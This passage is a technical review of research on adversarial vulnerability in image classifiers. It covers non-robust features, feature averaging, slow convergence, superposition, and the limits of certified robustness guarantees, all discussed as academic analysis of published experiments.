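Li, Wang and colleagues asked whether non-robust features help networks that learn without labels. They used three such methods:

- contrastive learning, which gives similar activations to altered copies of the same image
- masked image modelling, which fills in missing parts of an image
- diffusion models, which remove noise

They trained networks with each method on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, then added a linear classifier. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy after training on ordinary images. Across these three methods and ordinary supervised training, the lowest ratio was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger dataset, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.65 with supervised training and 0.14 with a diffusion model.

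Attacks also transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods, even with the same architecture. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one learning method rather than "real" features.

This shows that the learning method affects which features a network uses, but it does not refute the relabelling result. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it predicts the label, and these features do so on new images. The comparison also disadvantages methods that learn without labels, because the visible content of an image in the non-robust dataset is unrelated to its label. A method that must reconstruct the image will mostly represent that content, and only labels would direct it to the faint pattern that predicts the class.

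### Feature averaging

The all-white and all-black images show that training can produce a fragile network even when the data permit a robust one. Wrong labels were essential there, but Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, prove that the same thing can happen with correct labels. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The data form k clusters in d dimensions. The cluster centres are exactly perpendicular and have norm √d, and each input is a centre plus Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, with similar numbers of clusters in both.
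- The network has one layer of ReLU units, in a number proportional to k. Half of them count towards the positive class and half towards the negative class, with fixed output weights. Only their input weights and biases learn.
- Gradient descent starts from very small weights and uses a very small learning rate. The dimension is at least of order k¹⁰, and the number of training examples at least of order k⁷.

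After enough training steps, the weights of every positive unit are close to a multiple of the sum of all the positive cluster centres, and likewise for the negative units. The network classifies nearly all unaltered inputs correctly, but changes with l2 norm of order √(d/k) can make it misclassify nearly all of them. A network of the same type with one unit per cluster would be robust to changes of order √d.

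The averaging comes from the way gradient descent updates the weights. At first all scores are near zero, so every training example has about the same influence. Each step adds the positive examples that activate a positive unit to its weights and subtracts the negative examples that activate it. The negative examples soon stop activating the unit, so they stop affecting its weights. The positive clusters all keep activating it, so its weights grow towards their sum. If the score for one cluster fell behind, its loss would be larger and the next steps would raise that score more. The network can minimise the loss without telling clusters of the same class apart.

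The researchers ran a simulation with d = 3,072 and k = 10, with five clusters per class. Each centre has a norm of √3,072 = 55.4. If the averaging network's weights are scaled to be exact sums of centres, it gives an input at a positive centre a score of 3,072. The most effective attack subtracts all five positive centres and adds all five negative ones. The sum of ten perpendicular vectors of length 55.4 has length 55.4 × √10 = 175, so the distance to the boundary is 3,072/175 = 17.5.

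A network with one unit per cluster can have thresholds that keep each unit at zero until the input is halfway to that unit's cluster centre. An attacker then has to move the input halfway from its own cluster's centre to a centre in the other class, a distance of 55.4 × √2 / 2 = 39.2. Subtracting the other positive centres no longer helps, because their units are already at zero. The noise barely affects either distance, since its standard deviation along any one direction is only 1.

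A second theorem, under similar assumptions, shows that training on more detailed labels solves the problem. If the network is trained to name the cluster instead of the class, gradient descent aligns each unit with a single centre. Adding up the cluster probabilities then gives a two-class classifier that withstands changes of order √d. Detailed labels do not guarantee this robustness by themselves. Li, Pan and colleagues also construct a fragile network that names every cluster correctly, but gradient descent does not arrive at it.

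To test the idea on photographs, they merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They took a network already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its last layer with a two-layer network, and compared the new weights with each class's average activations. With two labels, the weights for a group aligned about equally with all five of its classes, while with ten labels, each set of weights aligned mainly with one class. They also trained complete networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Under l2 attacks, the networks trained with ten labels were more accurate at the two-class task than those trained with two.

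These tests support the idea that networks average features across the classes within a group. But ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already train with ten labels, and Paiton and colleagues found that an l2 change of 0.5 was enough to make an ordinary network misclassify every image. For averaging to explain this, it would have to occur among features within a class, such as the parts of an animal. Li, Pan and colleagues conjecture that networks combine such features into fragile ones, but they have not shown this for ordinary ten-class networks.

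### Slow learning along low-variance directions

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, attribute vulnerability to training that stops too early. They call a direction on-manifold if images vary a lot along it, and off-manifold if they vary little. If the classes overlap along the on-manifold directions, a classifier needs the off-manifold directions to separate them, but gradient descent learns these slowly.

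Suppose class +1 has a second coordinate of 1 and a first coordinate from −2 to 10, while class −1 has a second coordinate of −1 and a first coordinate from −10 to 2. The first coordinate varies far more than the second, but the classes overlap on it. The most robust classifier uses only the second coordinate, which puts every input at a distance of 1 from the boundary.

The classifier may learn to use the first coordinate before the second. With a weight of 1 on the first coordinate and b on the second, it classifies every input correctly once b exceeds 2. The closest input is only 0.19 from the boundary at b = 2.5, but 0.90 away at b = 20. Accuracy is 100% at both values, so it does not show that training should continue past b = 2.5.

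The difference in speed comes from the step size. For a quadratic loss, each step removes a share of the remaining error in each direction proportional to the variance in that direction, and the step must be small enough for the direction with the highest variance. If one step removes all the error in the highest-variance direction, a direction with 1/10,000 of that variance still has 37% of its error after 10,000 steps. An earlier version of the work, *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024), links the severity of the problem to this ratio of variances.

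The theoretical results cover logistic regression and two-layer linear networks trained with methods that use only the gradient. In experiments on image classifiers, Haldar and colleagues found that longer training and second-order methods both improved robustness significantly without adversarial training. Second-order methods use the curvature of the loss to speed up learning in the slow directions. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations within each batch, suppressed the improvement.

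This explanation seems to contradict the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, in which the fully trained classifier is fragile because it gives a low-variance direction a large weight. The two models differ in how far apart the classes are in that direction. A large weight makes the classifier more robust in the second example, where the classes are 2 apart, but it puts typical inputs close to the boundary in the Gaussian example, where the class means are only 0.2 apart. Natural images may contain directions of both kinds, and longer training could then increase robustness along some directions while reducing it along others.

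Other experiments suggest that longer training does not always improve robustness. Mickisch and colleagues found that the average distance to the decision boundary fell late in training, and Nakkiran's network lost its robustness as it fitted the wrong labels. Batch normalisation might explain the first result, but wrong labels are a separate cause of lost robustness.

### Causes in the data and in learning

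Non-robust features are a cause of vulnerability in the data, because these patterns predict labels whether or not a particular network uses them. Feature averaging and fitting wrong labels are causes in training, which fails to find a robust classifier even though one exists for the same data. Slow convergence involves both, since the data determine which directions have low variance and the training method determines how slowly the network learns them.

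Most of this work reveals little about the computation inside a trained network. The relabelling experiments and Crawford and colleagues' measure use only inputs and outputs. The robust dataset depends on a hidden layer, but its construction matches all the layer's units at once and does not identify which ones represent non-robust features. Haldar and colleagues' theory describes the weights of linear models, and a low-variance direction in the input does not correspond to any known unit of a deep network.

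Feature averaging comes closest to a mechanistic explanation because it specifies the weights of each unit, and the best attack follows from those weights. However, Li, Pan and colleagues tested it by retraining with changed labels rather than by editing the units of a trained network. Their evidence about weights in deep networks covers only the final layers.

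## Explanations from features that share directions

Superposition, in which a network's feature directions overlap, is a proposed mechanistic explanation of adversarial vulnerability. The overlap lets an attacker change one feature by changing unrelated ones. The evidence for this mechanism is strong in small artificial networks. In image classifiers, attacks take the form expected from the overlap, but reducing the overlap has not made the attacks noticeably less effective.

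### Superposition and interference

Researchers who study features usually assume that a layer's activations h are a sum of feature directions v, each multiplied by the strength a of that feature in the input:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

A later layer can read feature j by taking the dot product of h with vⱼ. If every direction has length 1, this gives:

readout of j = aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ × (vᵢ·vⱼ) over all other features i

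The second term is the interference. It is zero when the directions are perpendicular, but a layer with m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions. A layer that represents more than m features is in superposition, and some of its feature directions must overlap. This overlap is hard to avoid in some networks. Stevinson and colleagues give the example of ResNet-18, which computes 1,000 ImageNet class scores from 512 dimensions.

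Superposition works on ordinary inputs because most features are absent from any one input. If a feature overlaps each of the others by 0.05 and eight of them are present at strength 1, the interference is 0.4. A ReLU unit with a bias of −0.4 removes this interference, but it also subtracts 0.4 from the feature when it is present. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that this protection fails if someone chooses the input so that many small overlaps add up.

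### How small overlaps add up

Suppose a target feature overlaps 400 others by 0.05 each, and an attacker with an l-infinity budget can directly change the strength of every feature by up to d. Raising all 401 by d raises the target's readout by d + 400 × 0.05 × d = 21d. Without the overlaps it would rise by d, so they make the attack 21 times as effective.

Under an l2 budget, the attacker must divide a fixed length among the features. The readout has a sensitivity of 1 to the target and 0.05 to each of the 400 other features, so the gain is the norm of these sensitivities, √(1 + 400 × 0.0025) = √2 ≈ 1.41. The best attack changes the target by 0.71 of the budget and every other feature by 0.035 of it.

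This requires very little superposition. A layer with 400 dimensions can represent 400 features in perpendicular directions. If the target is one extra feature along their diagonal, it overlaps each of them by 1/√400 = 0.05, which is enough to produce the 21-fold gain.

When n directions are spread evenly over m dimensions, the squared overlaps of any one direction with all n, including itself, add up to n/m, so the l2 gain is √(n/m). Five features per dimension give a gain of about 2.2, and a tenfold gain would take 100 features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis argue that the effect compounds, because an attacker can exploit interference in every layer. Ten layers with a gain of 2 each could give a total gain of about 1,000, but only if each layer can produce the change that does the most damage in the next.

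### Toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) introduced a small network for studying these effects in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It compresses a list of features x into fewer hidden units and then tries to reconstruct the list:

- h = Wx
- reconstruction = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. When most features are present in every input, the network represents about as many features as it has hidden units and ignores the rest. As features become sparser (more often absent), the network represents more of them with the same number of hidden units. The direction of each represented feature has length close to 1, so the sum of all squared weights is roughly the number of represented features. Dividing this sum by the number of hidden units gives the approximate number of features per dimension.

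Elhage and colleagues calculated worst-case changes to the input with an l2 norm of up to a tenth of the average input norm. The network's vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. They predicted that robust networks would perform worse, because they would have to give up superposition and represent fewer features. But they hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since there are good explanations that do not involve it.

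Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment to networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 networks, varying the chance that a feature is present from 100% down to 10%, and attacked them with a gradient step from a slightly noisy starting point. Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the networks arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip, but the ReLU may be responsible, because raising one feature in such a pair gives the other a negative readout, which the ReLU sets to zero.

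This experiment changes superposition only indirectly, by varying how sparse the features are. Changing sparsity also changes the inputs, which could affect vulnerability in other ways. Gorton and Lewis expect that effect to work against the trend, because fewer active features leave fewer ReLU units open to an attack.

They also tested the reverse direction by training the networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, this adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, average interference was about twice as high with ordinary training. This comparison avoids the first experiment's problem because the underlying data are the same, but the task partly determines the result. The network only reconstructs features, and attacks spoil the reconstruction mainly through interference,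 so training against attacks was almost certain to reduce interference.

The adversarially trained networks were also more robust than other networks with the same number of features per dimension, so the arrangement of the directions must matter as well as their number.

### Sparse autoencoders and ResNet18

In a toy model the feature directions are known, but in an image classifier they have to be estimated, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network trained on the activations of one layer. It converts the layer's N activations into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and reconstructs the activations as a sum of learned directions weighted by those numbers. Each learned direction is a candidate feature. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the numbers. Another design has no penalty and keeps only the k largest numbers.

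Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on the activations of ResNet18 image classifiers, one with ordinary ImageNet training and the others with adversarial training at l2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. Whether the autoencoders kept 8, 16 or 32 numbers, they reconstructed the activations of the more robust classifiers more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as evidence that these classifiers have less superposition, since a layer with more features, packed more densely, should be harder to reconstruct. They could not think of another way for robustness to lower the reconstruction error.

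But the autoencoder's reconstruction error also depends on how many features are active in each image. Suppose that one layer has 100 perpendicular feature directions and each image activates 8 of them, while another layer has 50 and each image activates 40. An autoencoder that keeps 8 numbers per image can reconstruct the first layer perfectly but the second only roughly, even though the features don't overlap in either layer. Adversarial training might therefore lower the error simply by reducing the number of active features. In their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also conclude that untested confounds limit the use of this error as a proxy for interference.

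A second ResNet18 result has a similar weakness. In the last of the four stages, a clean image activated 126 autoencoder features on average, compared with 128 for an image attacked with a single-step gradient method and 351 for one attacked with projected gradient descent. The larger increase fits the idea that attacks exploit many interfering features at once. But an autoencoder trained on clean images may need more of its features to describe any unusual activation, whatever caused it.

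Sparse autoencoder reconstructions preserve much of what makes an attack work. Stevinson and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in a large vision transformer with an autoencoder's reconstruction. On attacked images that the model had misclassified, this raised accuracy from 0% to only 1–2% in three of the four layers they tried, and to 11% in the last layer.

### Deriving the attack from the overlaps

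In the toy classifier of Stevinson and colleagues, each input lists the amount of evidence for each of k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses the input to m dimensions by multiplying it by a matrix E, then scores class c by taking the dot product of the compressed vector with a class direction w_c.

An attacker who wants to move the answer from class s to class t has to raise the score of t relative to s. A change δ to the input moves the compressed vector by Eδ, so it changes the difference between the two scores by:

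(w_t − w_s)·Eδ = δ·Eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

Among changes δ of a given l2 length, (w_t − w_s)·Eδ is largest when δ points in the direction of Eᵀ(w_t − w_s). In the trained networks, E also represents the evidence for each class c along a direction close to w_c. The best attack therefore changes the evidence for each class in proportion to w_c·(w_t − w_s), the overlap of w_c with the direction from w_s to w_t.

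For example, suppose four classes share two dimensions, with directions pointing east, north, west and south. An input with evidence of 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 for these classes, in that order, belongs to the class "east". Opposite directions cancel, so the compressed vector is (0.6, 0.2), and east leads north by 0.4. The best attack towards north lowers the evidence for east and south and raises it for north and west, all by the same amount. If that amount is 0.1, the evidence becomes 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. East still has the most evidence, but the compressed vector is now (0.4, 0.4), so the network's scores for east and north tie. The change in evidence has length 0.2.

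With four dimensions and perpendicular directions, the evidence for west and south doesn't affect whether the network answers east or north. To make those two tie, the attacker has to change the evidence for each by 0.2, a total length of 0.28. Both then have evidence of 0.5, so the correct answer is tied as well. No attack succeeded on the networks without compression because they solve the task exactly, so an attacker can't change their answer without changing the correct one.

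In the compressed networks, the attacks found by projected gradient descent had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 to the derived attacks. Methods that search without computing gradients found less similar attacks. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, a method that estimates gradients from small random changes reached 0.79, and a random search reached 0.55.

Stevinson and colleagues kept one class's direction perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then left the network's evidence for that class unchanged. This result is the best support for the claim that the attacks depend on overlap between class directions.

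### An independent replication

An independent replication in 2026 reproduced the main toy results. It found a cosine similarity of 1.00 with the derived attack, probably because its search continued after the answer first changed. It also added a more demanding baseline, the similarity between the derived attack and random changes that succeeded. This baseline was 0.64 for six classes in two dimensions, which means that much of the agreement there comes simply from the attack succeeding. It was 0.21 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, so the agreement in that larger network is more informative.

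Both groups measured accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.2 while varying the number of classes per dimension:

| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

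Accuracy falls steadily with compression in all four columns. Adding classes also makes the task harder, but that cannot explain the whole decline. In the original experiment, accuracy was 92% for five classes in five dimensions and 31% for six classes in two dimensions.

Stevinson and colleagues also claim that extra dimensions improve robustness when the number of classes per dimension stays the same. The first row of their results shows the opposite, and the replication found no consistent pattern. The replicators trained their networks four times as long and used random starting points and restarts, which the paper described but the released code lacked.

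### Transfer through shared geometry

If two networks' feature directions have the same geometry, that could explain why an attack on one often works on the other. Rotating all of a network's feature directions together does not change the dot products between them. The best attack depends only on these dot products, so two networks whose feature directions differ by a rotation have the same best attacks.

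Separately trained networks may or may not arrive at the same arrangement. Stevinson and colleagues expected the data to decide, because training should reduce interference most between features that often occur together. They compared 45 pairs of toy networks for each of three kinds of data:

- When features occurred independently, the overlaps of different networks had a correlation of about 0.17, and 5% of attacks transferred.
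- When features occurred in pairs, the correlation was between 0.25 and 0.47, depending on the network's size, and 33% transferred.
- When the classes formed a ring and neighbours tended to occur together, it was between 0.80 and 0.92, and 98% transferred.

The replication found the same trend but a different process. In a narrow bottleneck, features that often occurred together could end up sharing a single direction instead of becoming perpendicular. Correlations in the data seem to determine how features are arranged, though not always by reducing interference between related features.

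The transfer rates come only from toy networks. For image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues show that networks trained from different random weights have similar overlaps between their class directions, with correlations of at least 0.80. The similarity disappeared when training started from a transformer pretrained on millions of other images. The CIFAR-10 classes were then evenly spaced, in an order that varied randomly between runs. Testing whether attacks still transfer between these networks would show how much transfer depends on the arrangement of the class directions.

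### Attacks on vision transformers

To test the mechanism on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the pixel change pushed each class's score up or down. They compared this with the push predicted from the overlaps, w_c·(w_t − w_s). They left out the original class s and the target class t because the prediction would automatically match for those two.

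For CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the bottleneck had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. In one example, an attack that changed the model's classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps.

The correlation of 0.89 is less impressive than it looks, because the layer has only two dimensions. If attacks moved the compressed vector in a random direction on the target's side, and the class directions were evenly spread, the expected correlation would be about 0.64. The CIFAR-100 results are better evidence, because random movement in 20 dimensions would give a correlation of about 0.18, and the measured correlation was 0.61.

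All of this concerns the form of the attack. If overlap between class directions caused the vulnerability, a wider bottleneck should also make the network harder to fool. For CIFAR-10 and an l-infinity budget of 2/255, the measurements were:

| Bottleneck dimensions | Average overlap of class directions | Correlation with predicted attack | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on corrupted images |
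|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

The overlap fell by four-fifths, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points. As a share of ordinary accuracy, it fell from 20% to 15%. In the toy networks with two dimensions, reducing the number of classes per dimension from four to one raised accuracy under attack from 11% to 99%.

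Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to reject the alternative explanation that narrow networks are fragile because they have less capacity. If capacity were the cause, they argue, accuracy under attack should have fallen along with accuracy on blurred or noisy images. The argument is reasonable, but the same figures are evidence against their own mechanism as the main cause of vulnerability in these transformers. At most, the overlap of the class directions determines which of many available attacks the search finds. Superposition in earlier layers could still cause the vulnerability, since widening the last layer does not remove it.

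In transformers without a built-in bottleneck, stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that standard regularisation may create vulnerabilities. This conclusion has the same gap, because the higher correlation shows that attacks followed the overlaps more closely but does not show that more of them succeeded.

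### Counting features before and after adversarial training

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this with another measure based on sparse autoencoders. They calculated each autoencoder feature's share p of the total activation over many inputs, then the entropy H of these shares, which is the sum of −p × ln(p). The effective number of features is e^H.

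Four features with equal shares give an effective number of 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the effective number is about 2.6. Dividing the effective number by the number of units in the layer gives the measure of superposition. A value above 1 means that some features must share dimensions. In toy models, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the superposition calculated directly from the weights.

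In small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, adversarial training increased the number of features by up to 100% with two classes and reduced it by up to 60% with ten. Among single-layer networks, the smallest, with 8 units or filters, lost features on every task, while those with 512 units or 64 filters gained them even with ten classes.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their effective features, and the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. This gain disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

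Bereska and colleagues distinguish two regimes. A network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while a network without it has to use fewer features, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. They leave several patterns unexplained, including cases where mild adversarial training increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it.

Their results contradict the claim that adversarial training always reduces the number of features, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that superposition causes vulnerability. They report changes relative to ordinary training, so the number of features could have increased while staying below the point where features must overlap. By their own definition, for example, a layer of 512 units that goes from 50 to 100 effective features has no superposition before or after.

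### Two proxies that can disagree

Gorton and Lewis found less superposition in adversarially trained ResNet18 networks, while Bereska and colleagues found a higher effective number of features in the deep layers of such networks. Both results could be correct, because the studies used different datasets, training and proxies for superposition. Gorton and Lewis used reconstruction error, which depends heavily on how many features are active in one image. Bereska and colleagues' effective number of features depends on how evenly activity is spread over features across all images.

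The two layers without overlap described earlier show that the proxies can conflict even when neither layer has any superposition. The layer with 100 directions, 8 of them active at a time, has the lower reconstruction error, which suggests that it has less superposition than the other layer. But if its features are equally active overall, its effective count is 100, compared with 50 for the other layer, which suggests that it has more.

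Neither proxy measures the angles between feature directions, which determine the interference. Both also depend on the autoencoder's settings. For example, with a weak sparsity penalty, a larger autoencoder may split one feature into several and inflate the count. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using their measure only to compare networks analysed in the same way. The measure from the toy models cannot replace either proxy, because it requires knowing the true features and changes whenever someone rescales the weights.

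### From toy models to large networks

Gorton and Lewis seriously consider that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, and they argue that it could explain every related phenomenon they know of. On their account, perturbations look like noise because they alter many unrelated features, and networks learn from relabelled adversarial images because non-robust features are interfering combinations of useful ones. These explanations are plausible, but others fit the same facts. The toy experiments show only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, so they do not establish which explanation is correct.

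Superposition can be sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability, but a given network may be vulnerable for another reason. A linear classifier with two classes can be fragile, as in the earlier example with 10,000 weights, even though it has only one score and so no other features to interfere with it. Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge that an attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change, and that superposition may be the main weakness in networks short of capacity and a secondary one elsewhere.

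The toy models also make interference unusually easy to exploit. Their inputs are the features themselves, so an attacker can raise 400 of them independently. In an image classifier, the attacker controls only the pixels, and a change that raises one feature may lower another. The earlier layers, which the toy models leave out, determine whether a small pixel change can activate many interfering features in the right proportions.

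Shi and colleagues conclude that researchers have found a link between shared directions and vulnerability in controlled examples, but that how common the mechanism is in deep networks remains unresolved. To settle this, researchers would need to change how much the features in a trained image classifier overlap without changing the features themselves or the classifier's accuracy. Gorton and Lewis say they know of no way to do this. Bereska and colleagues suggest building networks whose architecture limits superposition in every layer, then measuring their robustness.

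## What a certified radius guarantees in use

A certified radius for an input x guarantees only that this classifier's answer stays the same within that distance of x in the stated norm. If the radius comes from randomized smoothing, the guarantee holds with high probability. It does not establish that the answer is correct or that x had not already been altered.

In the laboratory, researchers compute certified accuracy on unaltered test images with known labels. As Mangal and colleagues explain, a deployed classifier can also compute a certificate for each input and abstain when it cannot certify one. In deployment, nobody knows the correct label, and someone may have altered the input before the classifier received it.

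### Certificates for altered inputs

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certification does not yet amount to security. One of their reasons is a paradox they call "detection without distinction". In general, the certified radius bounds the distance from an input x to the nearest input that the model classifies differently. Researchers usually describe it as a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which assumes that x is unaltered and correctly classified. If x is already an adversarial example, the nearest input with a different classification may be the original image. Clean and attacked inputs can both receive certificates, so a certificate cannot be used to tell them apart.

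An extreme case is a classifier that gives the same class a probability of 0.75 under noise for every input. The smoothing formula then gives every input a certified radius of 0.67σ, but with ten equally common classes, the classifier would be right 10% of the time.

Mangal and colleagues proved a theorem in 2023 that seems to contradict this. If an attacker never exceeds a budget ε, and the classifier certifies the input it receives at radius ε, then that input is not an adversarial example. This is because the original input lies within ε of the received one, so it is inside the certified ball and gets the same answer.

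Both claims are correct, because the theorem assumes that the attacker stays within the budget, and Cullen and colleagues do not assume this. Even if the attacker does stay within the budget, the certificate shows only that the attack did not change the classifier's label. If the classifier mislabels the original image, it can certify the same wrong label for the altered one.

An attacker who wants a certificate for a wrong answer must change the input by at least the sum of the original and altered inputs' certified radii, because certified balls with different answers cannot overlap. In an example from Vo, Haq and colleagues, in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, the original image had a radius of 0.40 and the altered, misclassified one had a radius of 1.23. The change therefore needed an l2 length of at least 1.63, and its actual length was 4.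 This is still a visually small change. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, it would alter each value by about 2.6 brightness levels out of 255, although this attack concentrates the change in parts of the image.

Vo and colleagues tested smoothed ImageNet classifiers on 100 correctly classified images for each network and noise level. Against an ensemble of three networks with σ = 0.25, nearly all untargeted attacks succeeded, compared with about 40% for an earlier method. A classifier with a diffusion denoiser resisted better, with attack success rates from 30% to 100% depending on the budget. The researchers stress that the certificates remain valid.

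They also asked people to compare the new images with those from the earlier attack, and people picked the new ones as more natural in 58% to 74% of choices. Since both images in each pair were altered, this does not show that people would overlook the change.

A large radius is thus weak evidence of a correct answer when an attacker may have chosen the input. It is probably better evidence for natural inputs. In work on camera-based control systems cited by Mangal and colleagues, robustly trained networks tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were locally robust.

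The absence of a certificate is not reliable information, because a certifier can fail on a harmless input and an attacker can make it fail on purpose. Cullen and colleagues disagree, and consider it the only reliable information that certification currently provides. Vo and colleagues tried to make a single smoothed network with σ = 0.5 predict a chosen class by applying a change of length 2 to the input, and 84% of their attempts made it abstain. If the system sends such inputs to a person for review, an attacker can overwhelm the reviewers.

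### The case for certifying norm-bounded robustness

Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers do not stay within norm balls, but they defend robustness within a small ball as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. A better requirement would cover every change that leaves an image looking the same to a person, but they doubt that anyone can specify this formally. If a second network judged the similarity, an attacker might fool both networks at once.

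They also argue that norm balls are useful even for changes that are not small in a norm. A rotation can change many pixels by a large amount, but one can describe it by its angle, bound the angle, and certify the answer for every rotation within that bound.

Their other main argument is that certification ends the cycle in which each defence falls to a later attack. In an example from Cullen and colleagues, adversarial training countered single-step attacks, researchers then developed multi-step attacks, and defensive distillation countered those until a later attack broke it too. A certificate does not depend on any particular attack, so future attacks within the budget cannot defeat it.

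Mangal and colleagues prove that, over a whole distribution of inputs, no attacker with budget ε can push accuracy below the certified accuracy at ε. The proof assumes that inputs with different labels are at least 2ε apart and that the correct label stays the same within ε of every input. Accuracy measured under attack offers no such guarantee. Attacks outside the budget, such as Vo and colleagues', can still continue the cycle of attack and defence.

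Cullen and colleagues agree that partial protection is better than none, but worry that users who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other precautions, which would turn certification into "security theater". They support this claim about users by analogy with differential privacy rather than by measuring how users interpret certificates. Their technical claims are better supported. They do not propose abandoning certification, but want organisations to treat a radius as one input to a wider risk assessment, and researchers to report costs and test on more varied data.

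### From tested inputs to new ones

Certificates for test images do not carry over to other images. Izza and Marques-Silva, in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, illustrate this with a classifier that takes a single number. Its training inputs are 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0, and 0.7 and 1 in class 1. Trained with a standard linear method, the classifier switches from class 0 to class 1 at about 0.6946. The nearest training input is 0.7, so all five training inputs have a radius of at least 0.0054. A new input of 0.695 has a radius of only 0.0004, and inputs closer to the switching point have even smaller radii.

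If a classifier of real-valued inputs gives more than one answer, some inputs lie arbitrarily close to others that it classifies differently, so no positive radius holds everywhere. Izza and Marques-Silva confirmed this for three small networks by searching the whole input space with an exact verifier. In under a minute for each network, the verifier found two inputs with different answers that differed by at most 0.001 in any coordinate. For two convolutional networks, the search reached its one-hour limit. The inputs the verifier found need not resemble any real image.

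Their conclusion that nobody can certify the robustness of such classifiers holds if certification means one radius for all possible inputs, but most researchers claim less. Certified accuracy estimates how often new inputs from the same source as the test images will be correctly classified and certified. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, an estimate from 10,000 test images is within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence. Smoothing studies often use only 1% of the ImageNet validation set, or 500 images, which widens the margin to 6 points. The estimate may also be wrong if the inputs in use come from a different source, such as another camera.

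A classifier that is allowed to abstain can offer a global guarantee that any two inputs within ε of each other receive the same answer unless it abstains on at least one of them. Lipschitz-based classifiers are well suited to this because their certificates take little computation.

### Excessive invariance

A larger certified radius is not always better. Suppose that in the one-number example the correct class changes at 0.5. The classifier labels the input 0.4 correctly, with a certified radius of 0.29. But it misclassifies every input from 0.5 up to 0.69, all of which lie within that radius. This is called excessive invariance, in which the network's output stays the same where the correct class changes.

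An attacker can exploit this failure by changing the input's true class without changing the network's answer, for instance by moving 0.4 to 0.55. An ordinary attack would never reveal the failure, because it searches for changes that alter the network's answer. Certified accuracy does not reveal it either, because 0.4 counts as a success at every radius up to 0.29.

The same can happen with images. An l2 budget of 2.83 on MNIST is enough to turn eight black pixels white, which might add the bar that makes a 1 into a 7. If a network's certified radius for the 1 is larger than 2.83, it must also call the new digit a 1. Certified training can encourage such errors, because it rewards the network for giving the same answer throughout the ball around each training image, even if the correct label changes within it.

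Mangal and colleagues' theorem about accuracy assumes that the correct label does not change within the certified radius. The measured separation of standard datasets does not confirm this assumption, because the correct label may still change close to an image. The assumption is very plausible at the small radii of most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet certificates, because the permitted changes are barely visible, but it becomes doubtful at large radii. Cullen and colleagues note that a radius of 2 is hard to interpret without knowing how close together the data lie.

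### Changes of another kind

A certificate in one norm gives only limited protection in another. The l2 certificates from smoothing cover only tiny l-infinity changes, and the reverse conversion, which Cullen and colleagues also derive, is weak too. An l-infinity certificate of 8/255 guarantees an l2 radius of only 8/255, or about 0.03, because an attacker could put any larger l2 change entirely into a single pixel value and exceed the l-infinity limit.

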